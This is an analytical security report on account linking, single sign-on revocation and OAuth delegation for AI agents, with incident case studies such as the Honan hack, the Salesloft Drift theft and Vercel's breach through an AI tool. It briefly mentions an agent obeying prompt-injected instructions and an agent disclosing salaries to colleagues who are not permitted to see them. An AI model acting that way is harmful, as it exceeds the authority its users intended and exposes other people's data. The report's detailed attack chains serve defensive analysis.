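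### Linking accounts by email address

A relying party often has to decide whether a person arriving through single sign-on already has an account. Many compare email addresses. If the address Google reports matches the one on an existing account, the site treats both as belonging to the same person and links them. This prevents duplicate accounts, and Facebook's guidelines for relying parties recommend it. In the 2022 audit, Ghasemisharif and colleagues counted failure to merge such accounts as a flaw and found it in about a tenth of cases.

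Linking also extends an identity provider's reach to accounts whose owners never connected them to it. In 2018, the exercise-recording service Strava let anyone logged in to a Facebook account connect it to a Strava account registered to the same email address, without entering the Strava password.

Linking accounts is also dangerous if the site never checked who owned the email address on the older account. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (Sudhodanan and Paverd, 2022) examines attacks in which someone registers an account with another person's email address before that person joins the site. If the site lets people use an account before they have confirmed the address, the impostor can set a password and wait. When the owner of the address later arrives through single sign-on, the site links the two accounts. The owner sees what looks like a new account, but the impostor's password still works.

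Researchers tested 75 of the 150 most popular websites. Of the 54 sites that had the necessary features, 13 were vulnerable to this form of the problem. The researchers also tested four related weaknesses, such as sessions that remain open after a password reset, and found at least one of the five at 35 of the 75 sites. The impostor needs only the victim's email address, not access to their mailbox or identity provider account. But the impostor has to guess which services the victim will join, and the victim has to ignore the confirmation message that many sites send.

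In most cases the relying party failed to make the check, but the identity provider can also be at fault. Some providers let people open accounts under email addresses they haven't proved they own, and a relying party that trusts the provider then accepts the unverified address. Zoom had both problems and fixed them after the researchers reported them. The researchers reported all 56 weaknesses they found to the companies, so fewer of these sites are probably vulnerable now.

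Sudhodanan and Paverd recommend that a site confirm the email address before allowing any use of an account. They also recommend that, before linking two accounts, the site make the user prove control of both, for example by entering or resetting the older account's password. Under NIST's guidelines, a relying party recognises a returning user by the identity provider together with an identifier that the provider assigns to the user. The guidelines advise against putting an email address in that identifier, and forbid it at the two higher of their three assurance levels. A site that follows this advice still needs a safe way to make the first link to an existing account.

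### The case for single sign-on

Single sign-on removes many passwords, and with them the risk that a password stolen from one site will open others. In the 2018 study, 93 of the 95 services let people sign up through Facebook without setting a separate password.

The login itself may also be stronger. Sudhodanan and Paverd note that identity providers tend to invest in security measures such as two-factor authentication. Single sign-on can extend the provider's two-factor login to sites that have none of their own, which made up a third of those Wang and colleagues examined in 2024. But this protection mainly applies when the user starts a session at the provider, and relying parties seldom ask for anything more after that.

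Another advantage is that the owner can find and withdraw most connections on one page at the provider, instead of trying to remember every site. Withdrawal stops new logins through the provider until someone approves the connection again, even if old sessions survive. But the list isn't always easy to read. In the 2022 audit, 36 Facebook registrations each covered more than one website. For example, the US National Cancer Institute's site and a design magazine's site both used the registration of Submittable, a company that handles applications. Registrations could also disappear from the list when their developers switched them to a test mode, and the user then couldn't change their access there.

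Whether single sign-on makes an account safer depends largely on whether it replaces the site's other login and recovery methods. If a site adds single sign-on but still resets passwords by email, someone who controls the mailbox can still get into the account (X ⇐ I ∨ E). If the site accepts only single sign-on (X ⇐ I), controlling the mailbox is enough only if it also gives access to the identity provider account. This may be safer when the provider has strong recovery rules, but a user locked out of the provider account would then lose access to all the sites that depend on it. Only 2 of the 29 websites in the 2018 study had no passwords.

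### Telling other services to end a session

To make revocation work across services, Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed "single sign-off" but didn't build it. The account owner would start it at the identity provider, which would change the password, end every session there and send a signed message to each relying party the account had used. Each relying party would then end all its sessions for that user, cancel its tokens and require a new login. A relying party that was also an identity provider would pass the message on to its own relying parties.

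Michael Jones and John Bradley had independently drafted a similar logout message for OpenID Connect. Their version let the provider choose which sessions to end and normally left certain refresh tokens valid. This suits an ordinary logout, when someone may want to log out of one device but stay logged in on the others. After a break-in, it could leave the intruder with access, so the 2018 study argued for ending all access.

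In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, approved a broader set of three final specifications. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, such as a device that no longer meets a company's security rules. The third, RISC, covers changes to the security of an account. A provider that detects a takeover can now use a common format to warn relying parties without waiting for the user's next login.

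The standards define how to send a warning, but the receiver decides how to respond. In May 2025, for example, Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) announced a connection that sends warnings about risky users to Okta, an identity provider for businesses. Okta can then end all of a user's sessions and revoke all their tokens, but only if the customer's administrator has set a rule to do so. NIST's 2025 guidelines set terms for relying parties and identity providers that share signals, but let them decide whether to share.

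Adoption so far is mainly among companies that supply identity and workplace software. *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) reports that eight implementations took part in the first test of the final specifications in October 2025, including products from Google, IBM, Okta and the Apple device management company Jamf. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) also lists Apple among the adopters. Tulshibagwale co-chairs the group that wrote the standards and is chief technology officer of SGNL, which sells products based on them. Apple has gone further than most by requiring the framework for organisations that connect their own identity provider to Apple Business Manager, its service for managing company devices and accounts.

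None of the eight implementations belonged to a shop, travel site or dating app like those tested in 2018, so the adoption figures are weak evidence of whether a consumer's old sessions would end today. A profile for making CAEP products work together is also unfinished. The OpenID Foundation opened its final public review in July 2026, but by mid-September comments had led the working group to plan revisions and restart the review, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

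Ending sessions also doesn't undo changes an intruder has made at a relying party. The 2018 design would make the owner set a new password at each site that uses passwords, which would shut out an intruder who had added one. But it wouldn't remove a second identity provider account that the intruder had linked, so the intruder could still log in with that account. Ghasemisharif and colleagues therefore argued that relying parties should never let a user link two accounts from the same provider to one account.

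## Delegated tokens and credentials found in data

When someone logs in to a shop through Google, the shop learns who they are but can't read their mail. A program that reads mail needs an OAuth grant. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes these grants as the main way for people to give consumer agents access to services such as email, social media and financial data.

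### From consent to refresh token

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the six steps by which an AI application obtains a grant. The protocol is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, and South considers it the most widely adopted one. Each tool or data source sits behind a server, and a client in the AI application sends requests to that server.

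1. The client gets an identifier that the authorisation server recognises. The authorisation server asks users for consent and issues tokens. It may belong to the company that runs the tool or to another company.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request lists the scopes the client wants and the server where it will use the token. The client also invents a secret and includes a hash of it, a scrambled form from which nobody can recover the original.
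3. The user logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
6. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the tool's server.

In step 5, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token. The client can use it to get new access tokens without involving the user, who takes part only in step 3. An assistant can therefore keep reading a mailbox for months, even if each access token lasts only an hour.

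### Scope, audience, lifetime and holder

What a token directly allows depends on its scope, its audience (the services meant to accept it), its lifetime and who can hold it.

A token can carry more authority than its task needs, because the provider decides how narrow each scope is. Google tells developers to request Gmail's full-access scope only if their program must permanently delete messages without going through the trash, since narrower scopes allow everything else. But Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists the same full-access scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP and POP3, the older protocols many mail programs use to fetch and send messages. An assistant that connects over IMAP just to read mail therefore holds a token that can also send and delete it.

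Even the read-only scope covers every message in the mailbox. None of the scopes in Google's list limits a program to certain senders, subjects or dates, so an assistant that needs only the invoices can also open password reset emails. Google also has scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. With these scopes, an add-on can view messages only while the user is running or using it, which helps if the owner's main worry is an agent working unattended.

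A token request that names several services can ask for more access than the client needs. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard for trading one token for another, lets a client request several scopes and several target services at once. The client is then asking for every scope at every service. Two scopes at three services make six combinations, even if the client needs only two of them. The standard therefore advises clients to limit what they request, especially the number of services.

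An audience limit works only if services check it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if several services accept a token without checking its audience, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token at the others.

Token lifetimes vary with their purpose. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, a token for a single call to an internal service lasts a minute, and in another the token lasts an hour. A token exchange normally doesn't produce a refresh token, but the server may issue one if the client has to work while the user is away, as many agents do.

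Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The alternative is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on identifying agents, describes a standard for this called DPoP. The client creates a pair of keys and signs each request with the private one, and the service checks the signature against the key recorded for that token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. Otsuka and colleagues think this matters more for agents than for people, because agents' tokens tend to last longer and pass through more intermediaries.

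Tying a token to a key doesn't protect against prompt injection. An agent that follows injected instructions still has its key and will use it to sign the harmful request, so the signature will be valid.

### Delegation and impersonation

Token exchange can produce an impersonation token or a delegation token. An impersonation token identifies only the user, so the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. A delegation token identifies both the user and the agent, and shows that the agent is acting for the user.

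The difference shows in two fields of the token. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose rights the token carries, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the party using those rights. In an example from the standard, "sub" names a user and "act" names an administrator working on the user's behalf. An impersonation token has the same "sub" field but no "act" field.

To request a delegation token, the client submits one token for the user and another for the actor. If it submits only the user's token, impersonation is the only possible result. Even with both, the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both parties. The user's token can also contain a "may_act" field identifying who may act for that user, and the server can check the request against it.

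Otsuka and colleagues explain that agents often impersonate users because OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one client then calls one service. Agents work long after the person has left and call several services in a row. If developers use OAuth without extending it, an agent either reuses the user's own token or relies on a broad API key, a fixed string that identifies an account to a service. South adds that agents which operate websites through a browser inherently impersonate users. They click the same buttons as a person, often in the person's own session, so the site has no separate token to inspect. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) notes that many personal agents can log in with saved passwords, which looks to a workplace application like the employee logging in.

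Impersonation is also common where companies could avoid it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, and the rest used credentials inherited from people. These figures are a rough guide because they come from a vendor's survey. Shared keys bring back the problem OAuth was meant to solve with passwords. The service can't tell which agent did what, and replacing the key cuts off every agent that uses it.

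A delegated token that names the agent but carries all the user's scopes allows as much as an impersonation token, unless the service has stricter rules for agents. Delegation makes such rules possible, and it makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the user's in the log.

South describes a problem that delegation would not fix. A chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a chat channel using the officer's permissions, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. The token could name both the officer and the agent correctly, but neither field covers the people who will read the answer. South found no standard way to restrict an agent to what everyone in a group may see.

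### A second agent and a third

Suppose a user authorises agent A, which passes part of the job to agent B. Agent B passes part of that to agent C, which calls a service.

At the first hop, the user approves A on a consent screen. A's token can identify both the user and A and list the approved scopes, but it already omits the user's purpose. For example, a scope for reading files doesn't record which report the user wanted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a tool call under the Model Context Protocol likewise carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it.

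At the second hop, B gets a token through an exchange, although the user may never have seen B on a consent screen. The new token may have a narrower scope, depending on the request and the authorisation server's policy. The exchange is a one-time event that doesn't keep the two tokens linked. If the user revokes A's access, B's token may keep working until it expires, because the standard doesn't require systems to pass a revocation on. If the authorisation server doesn't check who is asking for an exchange, anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

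At the third hop, C's token can record the whole history in nested "act" fields, with C outermost, then B, then A. But Jones and colleagues treat the earlier actors as "informational only". The service must base its decision on C and the token's main fields, so it can't refuse C on the grounds that it distrusts B. The authorisation server therefore has to judge the chain, which is workable if it issued every token in it.

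Often, though, C belongs to another organisation with its own authorisation server. Otsuka and colleagues note that the organisations then have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so software can't check that C received less access than B. They also note that no standard makes the organisations' logs compatible. They conclude that by the third or fourth hop, no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to perform which action. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organisations said they could fully see how their agents communicate with one another.

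South is more optimistic about simple cases. Within one company, a single identity provider and a central authorisation server can give each agent a suitable token, and existing versions of OAuth handle this well. Problems arise when agents work across organisations, hand tasks to other agents or act long after someone consented.

Otsuka and colleagues consider the gaps structural and doubt that engineering alone can close them, which seems too pessimistic about the record of who delegated to whom. Nested "act" fields can already express the chain, but companies lack an agreed way to sign, compare and enforce it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposed a consistent format for several kinds of token in April 2026, though only as an individual draft. Another draft that Otsuka and colleagues examined, for identifying agents and recording their owners, had the placeholder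 "TODO Security" instead of a security analysis. A better token format won't settle the harder question of whether C's action serves the user's purpose.

Narrower tokens also don't limit what B can do with its own accounts. If B already has access to a payment system, A may be able to cause a payment by asking B to make it, just as Bob could read a file through Alice in Miller and Shapiro's example. A's effective authority then includes some of B's permissions, even though no token A has held would show this.

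South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved. The problem is worst with tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer, because the issuer may have no record of the later tokens. One proposed remedy, OpenID Provider Commands, would let an identity provider directly instruct a service to end a user's session or withdraw access. South also distinguishes revoking an agent's tokens from removing the agent. An agent whose tokens have been revoked may still be registered with other systems that trust it. To remove it, a company must also delete those registrations.

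### Passwords and keys in readable data

A token that only allows reading can still lead to write access somewhere else, because the messages and files it opens may contain passwords and keys. If the data includes a credential that still works, the service it belongs to accepts it without further proof, and the token's holder can contact that service, the holder can do whatever the credential allows. With an administrator's key, a holder who was only given permission to read one mailbox can change or delete things in an unrelated system.

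Both companies issued their tokens correctly. The mail provider enforced its read-only scope, and the other service accepted a valid key. Intruders used this route in the 2025 Salesloft Drift theft, searching stolen customer records for further credentials.

People email credentials because it is an easy way to share them. *Cloudsweeper and Data Centric Security* presents a tool that finds plain-text passwords in a Gmail account and encrypts them, leaving the rest of the archive readable. A program with permission to read the mailbox could then read the message but not the password.

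The use of a password found in an old email is harder for the owner to notice than a password reset. A reset sends the owner a message and changes the password, so the owner soon finds that the old one has stopped working. Using the existing password changes nothing, and the owner can keep logging in as before. Measures that protect reset messages, such as the SEAR system that Li and colleagues proposed, don't protect passwords in ordinary messages.

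Two-factor login helps protect accounts whose passwords are found in stored data. In Wang and colleagues' notation, someone who has found only P can't log in to a site with the formula X ⇐ P ∧ A. Two-factor login usually doesn't help with API keys, which exist so that programs can connect when nobody is there to enter a code. A found key is in effect a bearer token, often with no expiry date, and the mailbox's owner may not know its scope. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox doesn't disable a key it has already copied, so someone has to replace the key at the service that issued it.

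The best-known measurements of exposed credentials come from published code. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a study by Meli and colleagues that found large numbers of secrets in public GitHub repositories. Many of the secrets still worked long after publication. This makes old data dangerous, because a key from years ago may be as useful as a recent one.

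The GitHub result shows that people leave working credentials in readable places, but public code isn't a good enough sample of private mail or company files to estimate how many a typical mailbox holds. People may be less careful in a mailbox they consider private than programmers are in a repository they know strangers can read. However, many mailboxes belong to people who have never used an API key.

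Security companies also publish large counts of leaked secrets. The 2026 paper warns against treating one such count as a census, because the total depends on what the detector recognises, what counts as a secret and whether the company removes duplicates. Finding a string that looks like a key doesn't show that the key works or that anyone has misused it.

Companies that host agents and other AI applications collect many credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets stored for its Spaces service and advised affected users to replace their credentials. The disclosure does not show how many of the secrets were used.

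Stored credentials make an agent's effective authority hard to estimate because they appear on no list of permissions. Finding them requires searching the data itself, and the result can change whenever a new message arrives. The search program also needs permission to read all the data, so it gains access to every credential it finds.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires of tokens

The Model Context Protocol's original design didn't include authentication. South reports that its developers added rules for authentication and authorisation in response to community feedback and technical discussions. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the protocol can connect a user to tools and services that belong to several organisations, so a weak rule at one point can affect the others. The table shows what the revision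 requires and what it recommends or leaves to developers.

| Matter | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the rules | Nothing, since authorisation is optional | Following the rules when a server communicates over the web |
| Scope | Servers recognise that a broad scope can include narrower ones | Clients request only the scopes they need |
| Audience | Clients name the intended server, and servers reject tokens meant for others | Whether the authorisation server can tie a token to one audience |
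| Lifetime | New refresh tokens replace old ones in clients that can't keep a secret, such as many phone apps | Short-lived access tokens, with no set maximum |
| Holder | Secure storage, and no tokens in web addresses | Any protection beyond that of a bearer token |
| Calls to other services | A separate token for each other service | How the tool's server obtains and stores that token |

The strictest rules concern a token's audience, meaning the service it was issued for. A tool's server must reject any token issued for another service, and it must not forward the client's token to other services it calls. Forwarding it could cause those services' logs to attribute the request to the wrong party, and could let a stolen token pass through the server without a proper check. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to use a separate token,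 issued by the authorisation server of the service it is calling.

The separate token solves the forwarding problem, but the tool's server now has its own access to, say, a customer database, and the client's token doesn't indicate how broad that access is. South observed in October 2025 that servers often used custom methods to obtain this access because the protocol hadn't standardised the step. The 2026 rules forbid the worst method, but the scopes a server obtains from other services still depend largely on its developer.

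A server that connects many clients to another company's service can also become a confused deputy. This can happen if the server uses one identity for all its clients and the other company remembers that the user approved that identity. A malicious client can then use the approval the user gave for a different client to gain access without a consent screen. To prevent this, the protocol requires the server to ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the other company.

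The July revision also discourages dynamic registration, which South criticised. This method let any program register itself with an authorisation server, which left the server with many clients that nobody could trace to a developer. The preferred method is now for clients to publish a description of themselves at a web address they control. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client must also register again when the authorisation server changes, and may not reuse its old credentials with the new one.

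The rules on scope are weaker, and they let permissions accumulate. A client should begin with the scopes that the tool's server asks for. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the basics. When a later task needs more, the client asks for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice. But the rule doesn't remove scopes when a task is finished, so an agent with a long and varied job can end up with a far broader token than any single task required.

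Otsuka and colleagues criticised the protocol three months before the July revision because an agent that had logged in to a server could use every tool on it. The revision lets servers require extra scopes for particular operations, so a developer can protect a tool that deletes files more strictly than one that searches them. It doesn't require developers to do this, so a server that accepts a single scope for all its tools still complies.

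Most of these rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the client. Under the protocol, these servers should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. Developers commonly store API keys there, where another program with access to the same settings may be able to read them.

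## What account-takeover incidents show

Surveys of reset pages, single sign-on and tokens show the links between accounts, while public reports of break-ins show which of those links intruders have used, in what order and how quickly.

### Mat Honan's linked accounts

On 3 August 2012, intruders took over the Apple, Google and Twitter accounts of Mat Honan, a writer at the technology magazine Wired, and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Honan's *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012) reconstructs the attack using Apple's support records, his own accounts and messages from one of the intruders, who explained the method after Honan agreed not to press charges. The intruder said they only wanted his three-character Twitter name.

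The attackers found Honan's Gmail address on his website, which was linked from his Twitter profile. Google's recovery page partly hid his backup address but showed enough letters to reveal that it was an Apple mailbox. Apple's telephone support would issue a temporary password to a caller who knew the email address, the billing address and the last four digits of a credit card on file. The billing address was in the public registration record for Honan's website, and the digits were visible in his Amazon account. Amazon's telephone support let an accomplice into that account after accepting as proof a detail he had supplied himself.

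The rest took less than an hour.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:33 | A caller to Apple support says he is Honan and gets a temporary password |
| 4:50 | A reset message arrives in the Apple mailbox, and the intruders use it to set a new password and move it to the trash |
| 4:52 | Google's password recovery message arrives in the same mailbox |
| 4:54 | A second message confirms that the Google password has changed |
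| 5:00 to 5:05 | The intruders reset the Twitter password and erase the three devices through Apple's service for finding lost ones |
| 5:10 | Honan calls Apple |
| 5:12 | The intruders post on his Twitter account |

Password resets linked the Apple mailbox to Google and Google to Twitter, and most large sites still allowed resets by email in 2024. The earlier link, from Amazon to Apple, existed because Amazon considered the last four digits of a card harmless enough to display, while Apple accepted them as evidence of identity. Someone who reviewed either company's rules alone could easily have missed the problem.

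Nothing stopped the intruders before they reached their target, but they did less than they could have. Honan pointed out that they could have used his email to reach his bank accounts or to deceive the influential people in his address book. They deleted his Google account, which held eight years of messages, and erased his laptop only to keep him from regaining control. The damage in a reported case can therefore be much smaller than the intruder's effective authority.

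Honan thought that two-factor login on his Google account might have prevented all of it. It would also have hidden his backup address on the recovery page. He regretted using an everyday Apple account as the backup for Google instead of a separate address kept only for recovery. He also argued that Apple should require a second proof before anyone could set up remote erasure of a computer.

Apple said its staff hadn't completely followed its policies, because the caller got a temporary password even though he had failed to answer Honan's security questions. But Apple's support staff told Honan twice that the address and card details were enough, and Wired's staff got into another account the same way three days after the attack. If staff were breaking a rule, they seem to have done so routinely. Honan also failed to answer the security questions when he called Apple himself, because the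 support representative spent about an hour looking at another customer's account.

Apple then suspended password resets by telephone for 24 hours, according to The Escapist's *Hackers Use Amazon to Crack Apple Users’ Clouds*. Amazon hadn't commented when Honan's article appeared. Honan said he hoped the last four digits of a card would no longer be enough, in an interview that Alabama Public Radio (2012) published six days after the attack. By then he had used Google's online tools to recover his Google account, but he had not recovered the photographs from his laptop.

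### The Salesloft Drift theft

To get into one person's accounts, the intruders in the Honan case had to persuade support staff at two companies. In August 2025, an intruder was able to use software to copy records from many companies because a single supplier held tokens for all of them.

Salesloft supplied Drift, an AI chat agent for sales. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Google analyst Tyler McLellan said that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder then used those tokens to read the organisations' Salesforce data directly.

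*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, dates it from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of data, including user lists and support cases, and searched the copies for credentials, including Amazon cloud access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main purpose was to harvest credentials. Support cases are a likely place to find them because customers sometimes paste a key or password into a request for help.

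On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Google said the attacks then stopped. Revocation worked better here than in the single sign-on studies, where most sites kept old sessions open after a user withdrew access. Salesforce checked Drift's tokens each time someone used them, so it could cut off every customer's connection at once. But the revocation came twelve days after the first known theft, and it couldn't disable an Amazon key the intruder had already copied. Larsen and colleagues therefore told affected organisations to search their own records for credentials and replace any they found.

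On 28 August, Google added that the intruder had stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mailboxes, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, its email and document service for organisations. The intruder could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically configured to work with Drift, and no others in the same organisation.

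This is good evidence that narrow grants can limit the damage from a theft, but only inside Workspace. Larsen and colleagues didn't discuss which outside services would have let someone reset an account through a message sent to one of those mailboxes.

The known extent of the theft grew during the investigation. Salesloft first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. After finding the stolen email tokens, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. Customers could do little to discover the theft themselves because the tokens were in Salesloft's systems.

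Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both may be fair, because Salesforce has so many customers. Neither shows how many organisations had working credentials in their records.

It is also unclear how much the intruder gained from the search. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, hadn't seen any further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations when CyberScoop asked in late August. That was only about a week after the last known theft, and some keys work for years. The intruder deleted the export jobs from Salesforce, but this didn't affect the logs, so organisations could still check what had been taken.

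### An AI tool's access at Vercel

The companies that lost data through Drift had chosen to connect it. In 2026, an intruder entered Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, through an AI tool that Vercel had never bought.

The tool was AI Office Suite, which Context AI released in June 2025. Its agents helped users make documents and spreadsheets and could act in users' other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

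In March 2026, Context AI detected and stopped an intruder in its systems on Amazon's cloud. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens. One of these tokens appears to have given the intruder access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Context AI had closed the systems that held the tokens, but the intruder already had copies.

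Vercel (2026) describes the links that followed:

1. The intruder used the access gained from Context AI to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account led to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the intruder entered one of Vercel's internal environments.
4. The intruder then found and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs.

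Environment variables often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later, and it reported the theft only of variables without that mark. It calls these "non-sensitive" because of how it stores them, but they can still contain secrets. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database credentials among them as exposed, and warned that deleting a project or account wasn't enough because a stolen key could still give access to the customer's own systems. By approving an AI tool, a Vercel employee could therefore have put customers' databases at risk.

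Vercel publishes software packages that other developers build into their programs, so an intruder who altered one might also have reached every program that used it. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies and found no tampering.

Vercel describes a takeover of the employee's Google account, while Context AI mentions only access to Workspace. Neither company explains how the token led to control of the account, even though a token's scopes normally allow less than that. They also don't explain how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Single sign-on or an emailed reset could have made this possible, but the companies haven't confirmed either.

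Vercel traced the incident to the compromise of Context AI, while Context AI noted that Vercel's settings appeared to let an employee grant broad permissions over a company account. These explanations are compatible. If Vercel had blocked unapproved applications, a token stolen from Context AI would have been useless against it, however poorly Context AI protected its tokens.

Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026 without giving the total number of customers affected. It had first identified a "limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts. It estimated that the compromise of Context AI's application could affect hundreds of users across many organisations. Neither company's statement makes clear what happened to the other users.

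In another supplier breach, the market intelligence company Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June in the systems that connect it to its customers' other software. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder accessed customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. The customers included the security companies Huntress and Tanium. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms had confirmed they were affected, and attributes the compromise to OAuth tokens. The firms' security expertise gave them little protection against an intruder using access they had given to a supplier.

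### Users who approve the attacker's access

Attackers can trick users into granting them a token instead of stealing one. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (September 2026) warns of attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers pose as officials, journalists or event planners and send a link, supposedly to a shared file or an identity check. The link leads to the email provider's real permission screen, but the application requesting access belongs to the attackers. If the victim approves the request, the attackers can read the victim's mail and send mail in the victim's name.

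Two-factor login doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to log in as the victim. The FBI adds that changing the password doesn't end the attacker's access, so the victim has to revoke the application's token in the account's security settings. OAuth keeps grants separate from the password for good reason, but a user who only changes the password after a break-in may leave the attacker's grant in place.

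The FBI advises people to verify a sender's identity independently and to authorise only applications they trust. That would help against an impostor's application, but it wouldn't have helped the Vercel employee, who approved a genuine product from a company that an intruder later broke into.

The FBI doesn't give the number of victims or describe what the attackers did with the mailboxes. More is known about EvilTokens, a service that sold similar access to criminals. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) calls it one of the top platforms of its kind and describes how Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September. Microsoft says the service opened in February 2026 and charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, and links it to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot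 for cybercriminals*).

One of its most popular features abused a login method meant for devices such as televisions and printers, which can't show an ordinary login page. The user approves the device's login from a phone or computer. Victims thought they were opening an invoice or a shared file, but they were approving a criminal's session. The criminal could then access the mailbox without the password, and could keep that access even if the victim changed the password.

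The codes for this kind of login normally expire after 15 minutes. Microsoft had earlier found that automation let a campaign consistent with EvilTokens overcome this limit and succeed more often than older attacks of the same type. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warned in May about another kit, first seen in April, that captured tokens for Microsoft's workplace services and got past two-factor login.

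Once inside a mailbox, EvilTokens' customers mostly looked for people to defraud. Its AI tools summarised and translated the mail, found conversations about payments, identified who could authorise them and suggested whom to impersonate. The next step often relied on a person, such as a colleague who would pay an invoice because it seemed to come from someone they knew. Surveys of reset pages don't cover this kind of step, and two-factor login on the colleague's account doesn't prevent it.

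According to Microsoft, criminals once needed days or weeks to find such opportunities in a mailbox, but EvilTokens found them within minutes. The tools made it practical to exploit thousands of mailboxes that might not have been worth a criminal's time to read, although access to each mailbox allowed no more than it had before.

Microsoft's two totals give an average of only about 1.2 mailboxes per organisation. This suggests that the criminals usually didn't spread from one employee's mailbox to many others, perhaps because a single mailbox was enough for fraud. The totals don't show how many outside accounts the criminals entered, and Greig gives no figure for the money lost.

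Microsoft sued together with Health-ISAC, a health-sector security non-profit, and obtained a US court's permission to take the service offline. It worked with other companies to seize 50 websites and disable another 150 domains. Police in London arrested two men whom Microsoft describes as alleged operators, and later released them on bail. Shutting down the service makes new attacks harder, but it doesn't by itself cancel access its customers had already obtained.

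### Why the incidents give no base rate

These cases show that intruders follow links between accounts, including at technology and security companies that should be better protected than most. They don't show how often someone who gets into a mailbox or steals a token goes on to reach anything else.

Incidents that spread far are more likely to be reported. Honan's case is well known because the intruders got through several accounts in an hour and he could write about it for a national magazine. The Drift theft drew attention because it affected so many companies at once. A stolen token that exposed one unimportant mailbox would seldom lead to a public report, so published cases will make long chains look more typical than they are.

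But some chains go unnoticed, because someone who logs in with a copied password or key may leave no sign that the account's owner would recognise. When Vercel widened its log search, it found a second group of compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context AI. Vercel doesn't think those break-ins began in its own systems, and it might not have found them without the first incident. It is hard to judge whether this undercounting outweighs the attention given to spectacular cases.

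The Drift theft comes closest to a measurement of what happens after the first link, because it involved many organisations and an intruder who was clearly looking for a way into other systems. Mandiant found no further use of the credentials, which could mean that few of these searches led anywhere, but its finding covered only its own investigations soon after the theft, and nobody had established how many of the 700 organisations had stored a working credential. The EvilTokens figures, by contrast, show a large number of compromised mailboxes, but not how many led to a successful fraud or to another account.

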